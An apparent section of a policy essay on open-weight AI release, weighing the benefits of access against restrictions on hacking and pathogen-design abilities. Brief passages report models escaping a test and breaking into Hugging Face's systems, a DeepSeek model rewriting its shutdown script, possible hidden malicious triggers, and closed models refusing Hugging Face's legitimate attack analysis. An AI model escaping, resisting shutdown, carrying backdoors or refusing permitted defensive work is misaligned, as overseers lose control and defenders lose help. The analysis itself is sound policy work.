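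This is much more likely for hacking, where small attacks are common and organisations can repair their systems afterwards, than for pathogens. Alexander is also mainly advising campaigners on how to use their political influence. A developer can hold back a model without political influence, and may be able to find out how dangerous the model is without waiting for anyone to die.

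## What is lost when access is restricted?

A developer that withholds a model while studying the danger also keeps it from everyone who would have used it well. Supporters of open release claim five main benefits: lower prices through competition, research on the models themselves, privacy and local control, better defence against attackers, and national independence. Researchers have measured some of these benefits, but the others are supported mostly by claims from companies that would profit from them.

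### The letter of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that policymakers in Washington then raised the possibility of cracking down on Chinese AI. A week later a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). It had 25 signatories at first, including Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. By 3 August, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

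The signatories argue that open weights let small companies, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying top prices for every task. They also say that competition will lower costs, that customers will avoid dependence on one supplier, and that many outside researchers will find and fix flaws. They give no measurements for any of these benefits. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a published model and modified copies are hard to trace. They respond that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. They want governments to fund computing power and shared data, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

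Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run models, and according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Meta can undercut its rivals by giving models away, since it earns its money from advertising. Nvidia would profit from wider use of open models whether or not they were safe, so its signature is weak evidence that they are safe.

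Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). It sells access to closed models, so it has an interest too. Three days after the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses.

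In Anthropic's statement he also disputed the letter's claims that publishing weights is bound to make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access is bound to favour defence over attack. He thought the reverse "at least as likely". His example was biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years. Instead of a ban, he proposed keeping advanced chips from China, stopping companies from copying models through industrial-scale training on the models' answers, and testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for dangers before release.

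According to The Decoder, The New York Times has reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. This doesn't directly contradict Amodei, because a restriction need not be a ban. But it is a good reason to judge both sides' claims by the evidence rather than by what the companies sign.

### How much money do open models save?

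Anyone with enough hardware can run an open (published) model and sell access to it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies offering the open model DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to different models. Only OpenAI and Microsoft offered OpenAI's closed model GPT-5 there. Between May and September 2025, open models cost 84 per cent less than closed ones on average, weighted by use, and scored about 90 per cent as high on a test of advanced science questions. Yet customers sent 80 per cent of their traffic to closed models.

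Nagle and Yue estimate that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by replacing closed models with open ones that were cheaper and scored better. They also estimate that existing users of open models would have lost between $350 million and $1.23 billion by moving to closed ones. The first estimate counts savings that customers didn't make, so the second is a better guide to what a ban on open models would have cost existing users at the time, though it leaves out the value of adapting models and learning from them.

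Both estimates scale up data from a marketplace that handled less than 1 per cent of the world's traffic, and Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter. But the paper at least separates the savings people made from the ones they passed up. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) warrants more caution because it presents economic benefits from a research project that Meta commissioned.

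Customers have since moved towards open models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, calculates that the share of OpenRouter's traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 per cent in January 2026 to 23 per cent in July. Traffic to these closed models nearly tripled over those six months, but total traffic grew almost eightfold. Users would therefore probably lose much more from a ban now than in 2025.

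Open weights don't guarantee a low price. Taboga reports that a standard set of tests cost $2,437 to run on Kimi K3 and $5,631 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but only $640 on Grok 4.5, a closed model that scored somewhat lower. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that people who run a model themselves pay for computing, engineers and maintenance instead of a subscription. Moonshot had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them.

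### Privacy and research

A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. With a closed model, it has to trust the provider to protect them. This benefit does require the weights, and it doesn't depend on a forecast, but only some users get it. Taboga thinks the people who can turn published weights into a working service are an important but small part of the market. Most of the rest would send their data to a hosting company, so they would still have to trust a provider, though they would have more to choose from.

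Local control doesn't make a model trustworthy either. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that independent tests found Chinese open models much easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards, and that several wrote less secure code for some users than for others.

Some evidence suggests that open models are good enough for sensitive work. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared nine models on cancer-treatment decisions. Only three offered a combination of price and score that no other model beat, and two of those were open. Four of the open models made serious errors in 4 to 8 per cent of cases, compared with about 21 per cent for the closed models that made bolder recommendations. But the open models made fewer serious errors because they were more cautious, and a company could train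 a closed model to be cautious too.

Research on the models themselves has a stronger case for access to the weights. A scientist can question a closed model through a service, but she needs the weights or the company's help to examine its internal calculations or test whether further training removes its safeguards. Published weights also let others repeat her experiment after the company has retired that version. Seger and colleagues suggested that special access can meet some of these needs, but then the company decides who may study its product. The letter's signatories go further and say that outside research may make open models safer. That is plausible, although finding a flaw doesn't fix the copies already in use.

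### Defence against attackers

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, closed commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the records of the attack because the material looked dangerous. The company used open models on its own machines instead. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but in this case they did help a defender when closed ones would not.

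Open models can also be as good as closed ones at this kind of work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested models on 50 threat-detection tasks. When given enough steps to finish, the open models matched the best closed ones, and GLM-5.3-flash did so for less than a tenth of their cost. Each model tried each task only once, so small differences between scores are not reliable.

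These results show that open models help defenders, but not whether they help attackers more. Hugging Face was also held up by the services' refusals, not by a lack of access to weights. A provider could have solved the same problem by verifying Hugging Face's identity in advance and switching off the refusals. Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in roughly this way, but an organisation that doesn't already have access when an attack begins can't wait for approval.

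### National independence

A country that depends on a foreign service can lose it suddenly. Axios reports that in the summer of 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks after a dispute over a security flaw. No government could have switched off already downloaded models in this way. The Hindustan Times editorial makes this its main argument for open weights.

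Some countries already build on published models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the Japanese company Rakuten built its largest model on DeepSeek V3 with some government funding, and Singapore's leading model is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both can keep using their current models because the weights are open. But if they need the next version to stay competitive, they depend on Chinese companies to publish it and on the Chinese government to allow it.

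### The case for openness at the frontier

Some supporters of openness think it matters most for the newest models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that companies are settling on publishing older models and selling access to the best ones. It argues that if every business comes to need the best models, workers and public agencies will have to rent them from a few companies, an arrangement it likens to feudalism.

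The author would permit open models by default and restrict them only if the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it in a way that has fewer drawbacks, such as controlling the materials for weapons. The evidence for a restriction should also meet a minimum standard of confidence. In August 2025 the author thought it fell well short, since even the best models gave attackers only a negligible advantage. That judgement is out of date for hacking, because by October 2026 an open model could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

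A danger can be large even when estimates of it are uncertain. If experts can't tell whether a release adds 0.1 or 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, the true figure may be 2, and the developer can't take back the weights when it finds out. Estimates of the newest models' benefits are uncertain too, so requiring confidence only in the estimates of risk would favour release before anyone had looked at the evidence.

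The article's author concedes that withholding weights and filtering requests "measurably lower risk" at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that open models are easier to misuse and harder to monitor. The author would even require outside tests before release if necessary, which is close to Amodei's proposal. The disagreement is mostly about what developers should do while the tests leave the danger uncertain.

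### Benefits from an option nobody uses

If unused options can harm people, they can also benefit them. The night cashier is worse off because robbers know he can open the safe, but a customer can be better off because her supplier knows she can leave.

Suppose a clinic values a company's AI service at 100. If the clinic has no alternative, the company can charge up to 100. If the clinic could instead run an open model worth 50 to it after costs, the company can't charge more than 50 without losing the customer. The clinic pays 50 and never downloads the open model, but it is 50 better off because the model exists. If moving the clinic's records would cost another 30, running the open model would be worth only 20, so the company could charge 80 and the clinic would gain only 20.

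Most of this gain is matched by a loss to the company, so it isn't a gain to society as a whole. Society does gain if the lower price brings in new customers. Suppose serving each clinic costs the company 20, and a smaller clinic, which has nobody to run a model, values the service at 55. Without an open model, the company earns 80 by charging the first clinic 100, but only 70 by charging both 55. It therefore charges 100, and the small clinic goes without. If an open model forces the price down to 50, the small clinic buys too, and its purchase creates a total gain of 55 − 20 = 35.

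The evidence that this happens with AI is thin. Nagle and Yue found that prices within each family of models hardly changed during the five months they studied, although cheap open rivals were available. *The Price of Progress* (2025) suggests that competition caused one large fall in prices but doesn't establish it. *State of AI* (2026) found that models priced 10 per cent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more, which suggests that customers weren't quick to switch. But expensive models are often better, so comparing different models can't show how customers would respond if one company raised its price. The large shift in traffic during 2026 gives companies with closed models more reason to worry about losing customers.

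An open model can also serve as a backup. If a clinic faces a 10 per cent chance each year of a service interruption that would cost it 100, and a downloaded model would prevent that loss, the backup is worth 10 a year in expectation. Its value comes from the chance that it will be used, as the danger of a weapon does. In a year without an interruption, the clinic gets nothing from it except perhaps peace of mind. Anyone who says that Shooter's game did Target no harm should also say that a backup does no good in a year when nobody needs it or knows it is there.

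An analyst who subtracts the harms of unused options from the value of a release must therefore also add their benefits. In the earlier example, a benefit of 100, minus an expected loss of 60 and 50 in harms that occur without use, gave −10. If the 100 left out the better terms and backups that people would gain from having access to the model without using it, and these were worth 20, the result would be +10.

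However, the clinic gets a better price because an open model can summarise its records, so removing the model's ability to break into other clinics would leave the clinic's bargaining position almost unchanged.

### Can people have too much choice?

Most of these benefits come from options whose uses people can name. Schmidt argues that choice is also valuable more generally, because we don't yet know what we will want. We value money partly for the same reason. People's tastes change more than they expect, they need to look around before they commit, and they learn from how others live. He therefore thinks societies should keep expanding choice well beyond what prosperous people in rich countries have now.

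This argument applies well to open weights, because a developer can't foresee everything that people will make from a model. The article in AI Frontiers counts more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. These figures measure activity rather than benefit, and some versions exist only to remove the safeguards. But if even a few of the others turn out to be valuable, a list of planned uses will understate the loss from a restriction.

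Schmidt disputes the view that people in rich countries already have enough choice and would be worse off with more. Experiments on choice, Schmidt argues, find almost no average effect and usually measure how people feel on one occasion. Someone may spend a tedious afternoon trying on jeans, but if he finds a pair that fits, he can buy the same style for years. Dworkin's examples likewise show that one extra option can hurt one person for a time, but more choice could still be good for a society over decades.

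He also cites Ronald Inglehart and colleagues, who concluded in 2008 from data on 56 countries that the freedom a society allows has a major effect on happiness. They measured how much control people felt they had over their lives. That depends heavily on democracy and tolerance, so the result doesn't show how valuable another AI model would be. His own historical argument is more direct. Anyone who declared in 1982 that Europeans had enough choice would have ruled out the internet and the freedom to work across most of the continent. We should be equally cautious about saying people have enough AI.

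Schmidt thinks some options add more than others. A fiftieth brand of bottled water adds almost nothing, whereas a decent home leads to many further choices. He also accepts restricting an option if it reduces people's freedom over a lifetime, as addictive cigarettes do, or takes choices away from others. A model that let strangers shut down hospitals would reduce the choices of everyone who needed treatment. His defence of choice is therefore a strong argument against restricting AI in general, but not against removing one ability that mainly threatens other people.

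### Which benefits need the weights?

| Benefit | Could a service provide it? | Would it remain without one dangerous ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Low prices | Partly, if several companies compete | Yes |
| Better terms from a supplier | Yes, if there is a good rival service | Yes |
| Keeping data on one's own machines | No | Yes |
| Studying a model's internal workings | Only with special access | Mostly, except for research on that ability |
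| Defence against hackers | Often, if the service doesn't refuse | Perhaps not, if the ability is hacking |
| Protection from a foreign shutdown | No, if the service is foreign | Yes |

People also lose less when one model is restricted than the table might suggest, because they can keep using the open models they have. Marginal risk leaves out dangers that existed anyway, and our count of lost benefits should likewise leave out those people would have had anyway. If a new model would be worth 100 to a hospital and the best open one is worth 80, the hospital loses 20 when the new one is withheld. But small losses add up, as small risks do, and if developers withhold every new model, the hospital will fall further behind each year.

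The letter's signatories mostly defend open models as a class, and Amodei doesn't want to ban the whole class. The Manhattan Institute proposes a compromise. American companies would get legal permission to cooperate on security, and in return they would publish capable models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would preserve most of the benefits in the table, with some delay, as long as evaluators could find the dangerous abilities and developers could permanently remove them.

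Removing a capability from a model does the most harm when defenders need it as well as attackers. A hospital's engineers have to find the flaws in its network before a criminal does, and a model that can't look for flaws is little help to them, so they would need a service that checks who they are and gives them the full model. By contrast, very few people who download a general-purpose model need it to explain how to make a biological virus more dangerous, and those who study such viruses for a living usually work in laboratories that a company could check.

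## How are dangerous AI capabilities being restricted now, and on what grounds?

Several companies already restrict models that could help people hack computers or make a pathogen. Some withhold the weights, some weaken the model, and some choose who can use it. The Chinese and American governments have also begun to control which foreigners can have the strongest models. We can tell from the reasons these companies and governments give whether any of them relies on the claim that an unused option does harm.

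### Withholding the weights

DeepSeek built its reputation on models that anyone could download. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that even its most powerful models would be open, according to aif.ru's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* On 3 December the company published a policy that lets it withhold models it considers too risky. It hasn't closed any model, and it says it is still committed to open weights.

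DeepSeek's policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of control, such as a model copying or improving itself. In each area, the company compares a new model with the strongest open model and with the best closed ones. A model that is unremarkable overall can therefore face the strictest rules if it is very good at hacking. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the conditions for each level.

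| Level | Ability in one area of risk | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | After its standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the best closed ones | After a red-line analysis and steps to reduce the risk, with the approval of its ethics committee; it must also consider a phased release |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | Only if the red-line analysis shows a documented margin of safety, and the committee approves |

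A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek says it won't accept. The margin of safety is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after precautions. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that every model being considered for download must also be tested without the online service's filters. About a week before the policy appeared, the evaluator Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the filters and 12 per cent of tests with them.

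DeepSeek's main reasons for restriction are expected misuse and irreversibility. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), the company thinks AI makes cyber and biological attacks easier for malicious people, and that developers have less control over a model once its weights are released. It also considers the benefits of openness, including the help local models give security teams.

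DeepSeek distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to deceive people but have no tendency to do so. That lack of tendency is less reassuring when people can download the model, because they may be able to retrain it to do what it previously wouldn't.

The levels depend on what other developers have done, so a model can drop a level without becoming safer. Suppose we score hacking ability out of 100, and the best open model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 80. A new model that scores 70 is at L2. If a rival then releases an open model that scores 75, the model that scored 70 falls to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis. This makes sense if only marginal risk matters, but each developer's release can loosen the rules for the next developer.

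Outsiders will also find it hard to check DeepSeek's decisions. The company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and it doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. It requires the people who test safety to be independent of those who manage releases. But according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the ethics committee includes people from the product and operations teams as well as from security and legal. 刘 says it is not yet clear whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

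Still, DeepSeek is promising more than Chinese developers have usually done. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of them.

### Weakening the model

Tencent cut back the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot AI did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, attributed the concern to expected misuse, saying that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". But the cuts followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools for serious cyberattacks, so the companies may have wanted models they could still offer abroad.

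Ding and Anderson report that recent models from these companies are also better at defence. If so, a developer may be able to weaken a model's attacks without making it useless to a hospital's engineers.

Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, thinks that leaving material about attacks out of a model's training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though he says no current method removes the risk completely. A model can still become good at hacking through ordinary programming skill, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview did. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also train it on the missing material.

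Z.AI, another Chinese developer, instead carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Such warnings help only with flaws the developer has already found, and by October the model could turn new security fixes for Firefox into working attacks.

### Choosing the users

Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview because it expects people to misuse abilities like the model's and wants defenders to repair their software first. Being the only supplier of a powerful model is also commercially valuable, whatever the company's motive.

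OpenAI restricted one ability of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. In September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full ability to a small group of testers. The reason is again expected misuse. Other users keep most of what the model offers, but they depend on OpenAI to tell a defender's request from an attacker's. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when closed models refused to help it analyse an attack.

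Some developers have also delayed creating stronger models. According to 刘, OpenAI said in November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Hospitals may start spending on defences as soon as they learn that a tool exists, so delaying a model's creation can prevent costs that a ban on publication can't, though a two-month delay mostly postpones them.

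### Controlling exports

In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Language models that the government considers "world-leading" could also face limits on their use abroad.

The list of targets suggests that the Chinese government expects misuse. Charles Li of TeamT5, an organisation that tracks hacking in the Asia-Pacific region, thinks that as Chinese models catch up with American ones, the government also increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets. An export ban fits this explanation because it would keep the tools from foreigners but not from the Chinese state.

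The Chinese government hasn't turned against open models in general. *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Webster, 2026) quotes President Xi Jinping's call in July to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". It will be hard to reconcile this policy with keeping the best models' weights in China, because publishing weights makes them available worldwide.

American controls have affected closed models most directly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Nationality is also a crude guide to who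 will misuse a model, since the order excluded foreign hospitals as well as foreign spies.

The American position on open weights is less settled. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable American rules specifically for open models, and a senior White House adviser had recently suggested that the United States should lead in developing such models. The Decoder has since reported that the government favours selective bans over blanket restrictions.

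Americans who worry about Chinese open models give several reasons. *Red Lines* (2026) calls China's advanced AI a serious and growing threat to national security. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's strategy of building the most advanced models may be losing to a cheaper, open alternative. The Manhattan Institute reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, that is, by training Kimi K3 to imitate it.

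A ban may be unenforceable, whatever the reason for it. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models. Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For a closed model, one chokepoint is the company's own servers, as Anthropic showed by switching its models off. For an open model, a government has to act before publication or control something people need afterward, such as advanced chips.

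### Proposals for graded release

Özcan and colleagues would replace each company's private rules with common standards. Developers would open a model only to the extent that they had shown, with credible evidence, that they could manage the risks. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests, because formal international standards take too long.

Supporters of restrictions cite expected misuse and irreversibility. They point out that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it, and that standard tests often miss the change. Licence conditions offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but someone allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes anyway.

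They also want common standards because one company may publish what another considers too dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's open R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests, but Anthropic did not use those tests to judge the danger.

Supporters of openness object to where this proposal places the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues require evidence of safety before release, while the article in AI Frontiers would permit open models by default and require strong evidence for a restriction. The two approaches lead to different decisions when experts can't tell whether a model is dangerous, because the first would delay its release and the second would allow it. When the evidence is clear, they lead to the same decision.

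The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American AI companies legal permission to cooperate in exchange for regular open releases. Its main aim is to benefit the United States. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads of open models on Hugging Face, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones. The institute wants American companies to win those users back.

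It acknowledges that few models may be suitable, since they must be strong enough to beat Chinese rivals, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal the companies' secrets. If Chinese models become more dangerous as they improve, there may eventually be no American model that is both competitive and safe to publish. A fixed schedule would also pressure evaluators to approve models, since rejecting one would mean missing a promised release.

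### Does anyone object to the option itself?

Those behind these measures and proposals justify them by appealing to misuse, the fact that publication is permanent, and commercial or national advantage. None of them argues that a dangerous capability should be restricted because it harms people even if nobody uses it. DeepSeek comes close to rejecting that argument, since it says, according to aif.ru, that its policy aims to manage risks without treating openness as a risk in itself.

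The loss of control that concerns DeepSeek doesn't depend on a person deciding to misuse a model, but it still involves the model doing something, such as copying itself or resisting shutdown.

The Manhattan Institute comes closest to objecting to an unused power. It fears that a Chinese developer could hide instructions in a model to make it behave maliciously under certain conditions. It knows of no public evidence that the Chinese state has done this, but argues that the burden of proof shouldn't fall on users as these models enter power and water systems. A republican political theorist could object to such a power even if its holder would never use it, but the institute treats it as a security risk because it might be used.

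Anthropic's stated purpose in giving defenders a head start is to stop attacks. The head start may also reduce a harm that occurs even if the capability is never used, because organisations with more time can avoid some of the expense of hurried repairs.

That nobody uses the argument doesn't make it wrong. Governments and companies may simply find attacks easier to explain to the public than the cost of precautions. We can test whether the argument would support a restriction by asking five questions about a planned release:

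1. Does the capability do harm even if nobody uses it?
2. Does the release cause that harm?
3. Would a restriction remove it?
4. Would the restriction create the same harm elsewhere?
5. Do the benefits of release outweigh it?

### An open model that is good at hacking

A model like this does harm even if nobody uses it, mostly by making people spend money. If an attacker could use it to turn a security fix into an attack before a hospital installs the fix, the hospital has to install fixes faster and pay for extra staff, whether or not anyone attacks. Its patients are also in the power of any stranger who could use the model against the hospital and escape punishment, which republican political philosophers consider a wrong. Having the model on their own computers does people very little harm, because few of them are tempted to attack anyone.

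Releasing an open model causes only part of this harm, because hospitals will already have reacted to closed models with the same ability, which have usually come out some months earlier. The open release adds attackers whom no company can monitor or ban, so hospitals may need to spend more. If people can already download an equally good model, another release adds almost no harm.

A restriction would remove the added harm only until another developer published something similar. Suppose publication would make hospitals spend an extra $20 million, and a restriction delays that spending by six months. If money earns 5 per cent a year, the delay saves them about $500,000. They may save much more by avoiding rushed repairs.

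Some kinds of restriction let the same harm appear elsewhere. If a company keeps the whole model to itself, patients are still exposed to the company and to anyone who steals the weights, and people have a reason to threaten its engineers. Under China's proposed export ban, foreigners would still be exposed to whoever held the tools in China. Removing the ability from the model avoids this, provided the developer doesn't keep an uncut version. But any restriction can make precautions harder for a small hospital that would have used the open model to find flaws in its own systems.

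The benefits of open release could well outweigh the harm a capability does without being used in an attack. Suppose open release gives hospitals $30 million more help with their defences than they would get under a restriction, but costs them $20 million in extra precautions. If nobody attacks, they are $10 million better off. The restriction is better if the expected cost of additional successful attacks is above $10 million. If we ignored the cost of precautions, that threshold would be $30 million.

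In this example, harm without use changes the decision if the expected cost of attacks is between $10 million and $30 million. A real hacking model could fall in such a range, because its benefits and dangers are both large. Nobody has measured the extra precautions or the extra help well enough to know whether one does.

### An open model that can design pathogens

A model that could design a dangerous virus would also do harm without being used. A family can't do much to prepare for a virus that nobody has made yet, whereas a hospital can prepare for hacking by repairing its software. Most of the spending on protection would therefore fall to governments, which might stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines or screen DNA orders. Fear might make up more of the harm than it does with hacking.

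Fewer people would have the power to attack, because a design is useless without materials, equipment and practical skill. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI showed no clear advantage over those with only the internet. But anyone with everything they needed would have power over far more people than a hacker with a grudge against one hospital would.

Governments had reason to prepare for pandemics before AI, since dangerous viruses also arise naturally. Releasing an open model causes only the preparation and fear beyond what natural viruses and already available models would cause. The first open model to give real help with a pathogen could add a good deal, but the tenth would probably add little unless it was much better than the others.

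A developer can probably remove this ability more cleanly than the ability to hack, because less of it comes from skills that ordinary users need. Someone with the weights could try to train it back in, but that takes suitable data and some expertise, which a novice may not have. As with hacking, the restriction lasts only as long as other developers also withhold the ability.

A six-month delay would help defenders less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. Organisations can repair many software flaws in that time, but Amodei warns that defences against a biological weapon may take years. For biological weapons, the main advantage of a delay would be that fewer people could attack while it lasted, which is a reason based on preventing use.

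If developers removed the ability and kept no complete copy, the same harm wouldn't appear elsewhere. Researchers who study dangerous viruses might still need a full version of the model, but a company could check their laboratories. A government that kept the ability for itself would be more troubling. An export control could keep the model inside a country, but not a virus, so the government's own citizens would be exposed too.

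Few ordinary users need this one ability, so the benefits of publishing it are small. Suppose they are worth $1 million, while the extra precautions and fear it causes cost $5 million. Those costs would then justify removing the ability even if nobody ever used it to make a virus.

It would rarely be needed to decide the matter, though. A government that believed release would cause thousands of deaths a year in expectation would already have enough reason to act. The $5 million could make the difference only if the chance of an attack were close to zero, and then the government would have had little reason to spend it.
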